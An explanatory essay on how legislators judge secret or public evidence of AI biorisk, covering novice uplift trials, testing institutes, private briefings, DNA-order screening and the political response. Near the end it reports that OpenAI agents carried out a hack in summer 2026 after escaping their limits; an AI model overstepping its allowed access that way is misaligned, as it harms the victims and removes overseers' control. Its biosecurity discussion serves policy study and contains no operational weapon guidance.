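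In the same discussion, an employee of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, said 1a3orn had overlooked that researchers in this field often have evidence they think would be dangerous to share, and base their views on both what they can publish and what they can't. The employee conceded that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered in *Propaganda or Science* that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach", and should say what evidence would count against its view, invite trusted critics to work with it, and pay them for their time.

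That is a high standard, but a group could meet most of it without revealing anything dangerous. Alexander Titus made a similar request to senators that December, at a forum on doomsday scenarios held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. He urged them to keep asking how much AI increases risk compared with a baseline, because nobody can measure the increase without one. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, mentioned that his firm had been running controlled experiments with AI developers that year.

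The comparisons that followed were less alarming than the testimony. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. In 2024, Anthropic tested people on basic laboratory procedures, comparing those using Claude with those using only the internet, and found no evidence that Claude helped.

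A later Anthropic test had a different result. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used the Claude 4 models, with the usual protections switched off, scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who had only the internet. Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and none of these studies had put many novices in a laboratory for long.

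### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did so in the summer of 2025, about two years after the testimony. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

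The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated afterwards that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a senator had thought it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds and that it does nothing. The trial would miss a doubling 64 per cent of the time, and would correctly report no significant effect about 95 per cent of the time if there was none. Hearing only that the result was not significant, she should lower her confidence in the doubling from 50 per cent to

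*0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40, or 40 per cent.*

If she had been considering a tripling, she should go down to about 22 per cent. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut novices' chances by a quarter or more than doubled them. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On that estimate, if 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, about 9 in 100 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 5 to 16.

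AI seemed to help people get started. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping.

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A legislator who had heard only about that score would have had good reason to expect AI to greatly improve a novice's chances in the laboratory, but in the trial it did not. A METR researcher helped to run the trial, and METR (2026) reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had made predictions and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

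The result counts against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, that a novice with an unguarded model would have all the missing pieces by mid-2025. But he forecast a substantial risk, and his three-year period ran until July 2026. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It also did not test whether AI helps people who already have some training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

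### Evidence on newer models

A reanalysis in November 2026 made the trial less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate among those who could have succeeded was as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent using the original count.

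So poor advice, and not just poor laboratory technique, probably held back many of the novices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped worse with badly written questions. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but a correct answer from a model doesn't show that a novice would understand it or manage the next step. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had already warned biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills.

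*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital tasks as novices with only the internet. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still judged the overall effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's September 2026 summary of *New York Times* reporting. He expected this could change as developers improve biology-specific models.

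Some developers now publish their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival company's model. The Beam group got lower scores, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Titus's question about baselines matters here because the trial compared Beam with another AI, not with the internet. The result may show that releasing Beam adds little to the existing danger, but it doesn't show how large that danger is. If every developer compared its new model only with the latest rival, each could pass the test while the total risk kept rising.

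Reflection says it is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, policymakers who want to know what 2026 models do for novices in a laboratory have to extrapolate from a 2025 trial. METR says trials lag because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running.

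### How officials get to see more

Government testing institutes have the best access. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models, often before release, and Anthropic works with it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess risks. Institute staff can ask a model questions that are too dangerous to publish and judge the answers themselves. The public gets only summaries, which can leave out important details. In May 2024 UK AISI reported that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but it identified the five models it had tested only by colour. A member of parliament could see from this that there was reason for concern but couldn't tell which company to question.

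Funding from AI companies can also complicate the institutes' independence. In 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to support medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million of government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be two thirds of the total if paid in full. The companies arguably ought to pay for the risks they create, but the government should make sure they can't influence which results the lab reports about their models.

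Classified briefings let legislators see intelligence that can't be published. Members of Congress can attend because of their office, but they can't repeat what they hear, and independent scientists they might want to consult usually can't attend. Before Congress authorised war with Iraq in October 2002, it had a classified assessment that wrongly concluded Iraq had biological weapons. The full version recorded disagreements between the agencies that the public version left out, but few members reportedly read beyond the summary.

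Other meetings are closed to the public but not secret. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced an hour-long session for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. All three discuss the dangers of AI publicly, so the session was presumably closed to let senators talk freely. In private, a senator can ask whether AI might really kill everyone without worrying about looking like a crank. But the announced speakers all take that danger seriously, and sceptics outside the room can't answer arguments they haven't heard.

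Public hearings can also move legislators. After Beall testified to a House committee about superintelligence, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking whether a country that lost control of its AI could create a threat to the whole world. Because these remarks are public, voters can hold both representatives to them. Schumer's 2023 forum was a compromise between public and closed formats, since the discussion was closed but his office published the written statements.

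An expert panel works mostly from public evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, draws on more than a hundred experts. Over 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers, who can object to drafts, but the independent writers decide what goes in. Anyone can read the report and look up the research behind it. A panel like this can tell a minister whether a company's claim fits the published evidence, but it is little help when the evidence is private. A panel that could read companies' unpublished studies would help more in that case, but readers would then have to trust the panel.

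| Channel | Who sees the evidence | Who can object | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Its staff and the developer | The developer and other officials | Summaries, sometimes without model names |
| Classified briefing | Legislators and cleared staff | Legislators, usually without outside scientists | Little beyond the decision that follows |
| Private briefing | Invited legislators | Those in the room | Perhaps the speakers' names or written statements |
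| International expert panel | Writers and advisers, mostly from published work | Advisers and reviewers, on drafts | The whole report |
| Published trial | Anyone | Anyone | Design, results and limitations |

Hong and colleagues published their results after a private review. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks before authorising publication. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, so the industry was represented in that decision. But the published paper contains the full results and the researchers' doubts about them, which gives critics far more to examine than Amodei's summary did.

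### Why a legislator might refuse to act on a summary

Senators can't question a study closely if they haven't read it. In 2023 they could have accepted Amodei's offer of a private briefing, but few senators know enough biology to notice a missing control group, and one who did might not be free to say so in public. Legislators already rely on regulators to read confidential files for them, and companies could give officials their full safety reports in the same way. That works if the officials are competent and willing to contradict the company. Legislators can also reasonably expect a company to disclose how it did a study, even when it withholds what the participants learned.

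Secrecy also keeps information from AI companies. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of who might attack and what they would need, partly because of "information access restrictions". The article explains that national security agencies restrict some crucial information. Officials may know what has stopped past attackers, while the companies know what their models can do. Both may misjudge the risk unless they brief each other privately.

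Companies also gain when policymakers believe their warnings. A model that could help build a weapon sounds like a powerful product, and costly testing rules burden small competitors more. Restrictions on downloadable models would favour companies that sell access to their own, as Anthropic does. In his testimony, Amodei warned that bad actors could repurpose open-source models if they became powerful enough.

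He also told the senators, against his company's commercial interest, that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Anthropic also disclosed its 2024 experiment, although the result made its earlier warning look premature. Common Dreams quotes its employee Evan Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks said developers who believe in this danger keep going because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead.

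A company's warning can be sincere and still be good for business. Legislators probably can't work out a company's motives, so they would do better to ask for a test that the company doesn't control. Such tests are still needed, as they were in 2023. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic blocked several attempts by scientists this year to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Outsiders again depend largely on the company's account of what the scientists wanted.

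Voters are in the weakest position to judge secret evidence, since they usually see only the conclusion. If Congress restricts a technology because of a private briefing, they can't tell whether their representatives were prudent or gullible. A government can reduce this problem by choosing measures that make sense even if the secret evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Rules on buying DNA

Screening orders at companies that make DNA is a good example of such a measure. A legislator can understand the case for it from public facts: anyone could order DNA, published research had shown that scientists could build a virus from it, and no federal law made sellers screen orders. Screening would make an attack harder whether the attacker got his ideas from a chatbot or a library, so a legislator could support it without deciding how much chatbots help attackers.

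Rules on ordering synthetic DNA still took years. In October 2023, three months after Amodei's testimony, President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy it only from suppliers that screen orders. Donald Trump revoked that order and issued another that would have covered privately funded researchers too, but officials missed the deadline for writing the rules. In February 2026, when Transformer described this history, screening was still voluntary, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to require it. In June, scientists and AI executives published an open letter asking for stricter controls. By November the United States had imposed new rules, according to a *Science* report that Homeland Security News Wire lists.

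Private briefings may have helped, and outsiders can't tell how much. But Republicans and Democrats publicly supported screening without needing to cite anything secret.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The Hugging Face hack and similar failures that summer gave legislators a different kind of evidence, which showed that something had gone wrong without anyone having to explain how to build a weapon. The victims had their own records, and outside investigators published their findings, so the public did not have to rely on the developers alone.

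Politicians responded to the incidents within weeks. Semafor reported in September that a consensus for a bipartisan Senate bill was growing behind the scenes. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and arranged his private briefing after the incidents. Representative Ro Khanna published a plan that included certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the hack, said it wanted to work with Congress on national safety rules.

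This reaction was faster and broader than the one to the biological warning of 2023, but the comparison has flaws. AI was far more capable by 2026, and many politicians were already worried. The proposals Semafor described were also not yet law, and bills are easier to announce than to pass. The hack involved agents that escaped their limits, so it isn't evidence about whether a novice could make a pathogen. But it gave legislators an event that both supporters and opponents of regulation accepted had happened.

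Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there is a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks to learn from, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. If a government waited for an AI-assisted biological attack before acting, that attack might be a catastrophe.

Regular public trials could provide some of the missing evidence. METR suggests running them about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests companies do before each release are still a good guide. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a government, but it took four people more than a year, and good staff are hard to find. METR thinks the plan suits models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can tighten their safeguards if a trial finds a problem. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded,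 so the evidence for downloadable models has to come before release.
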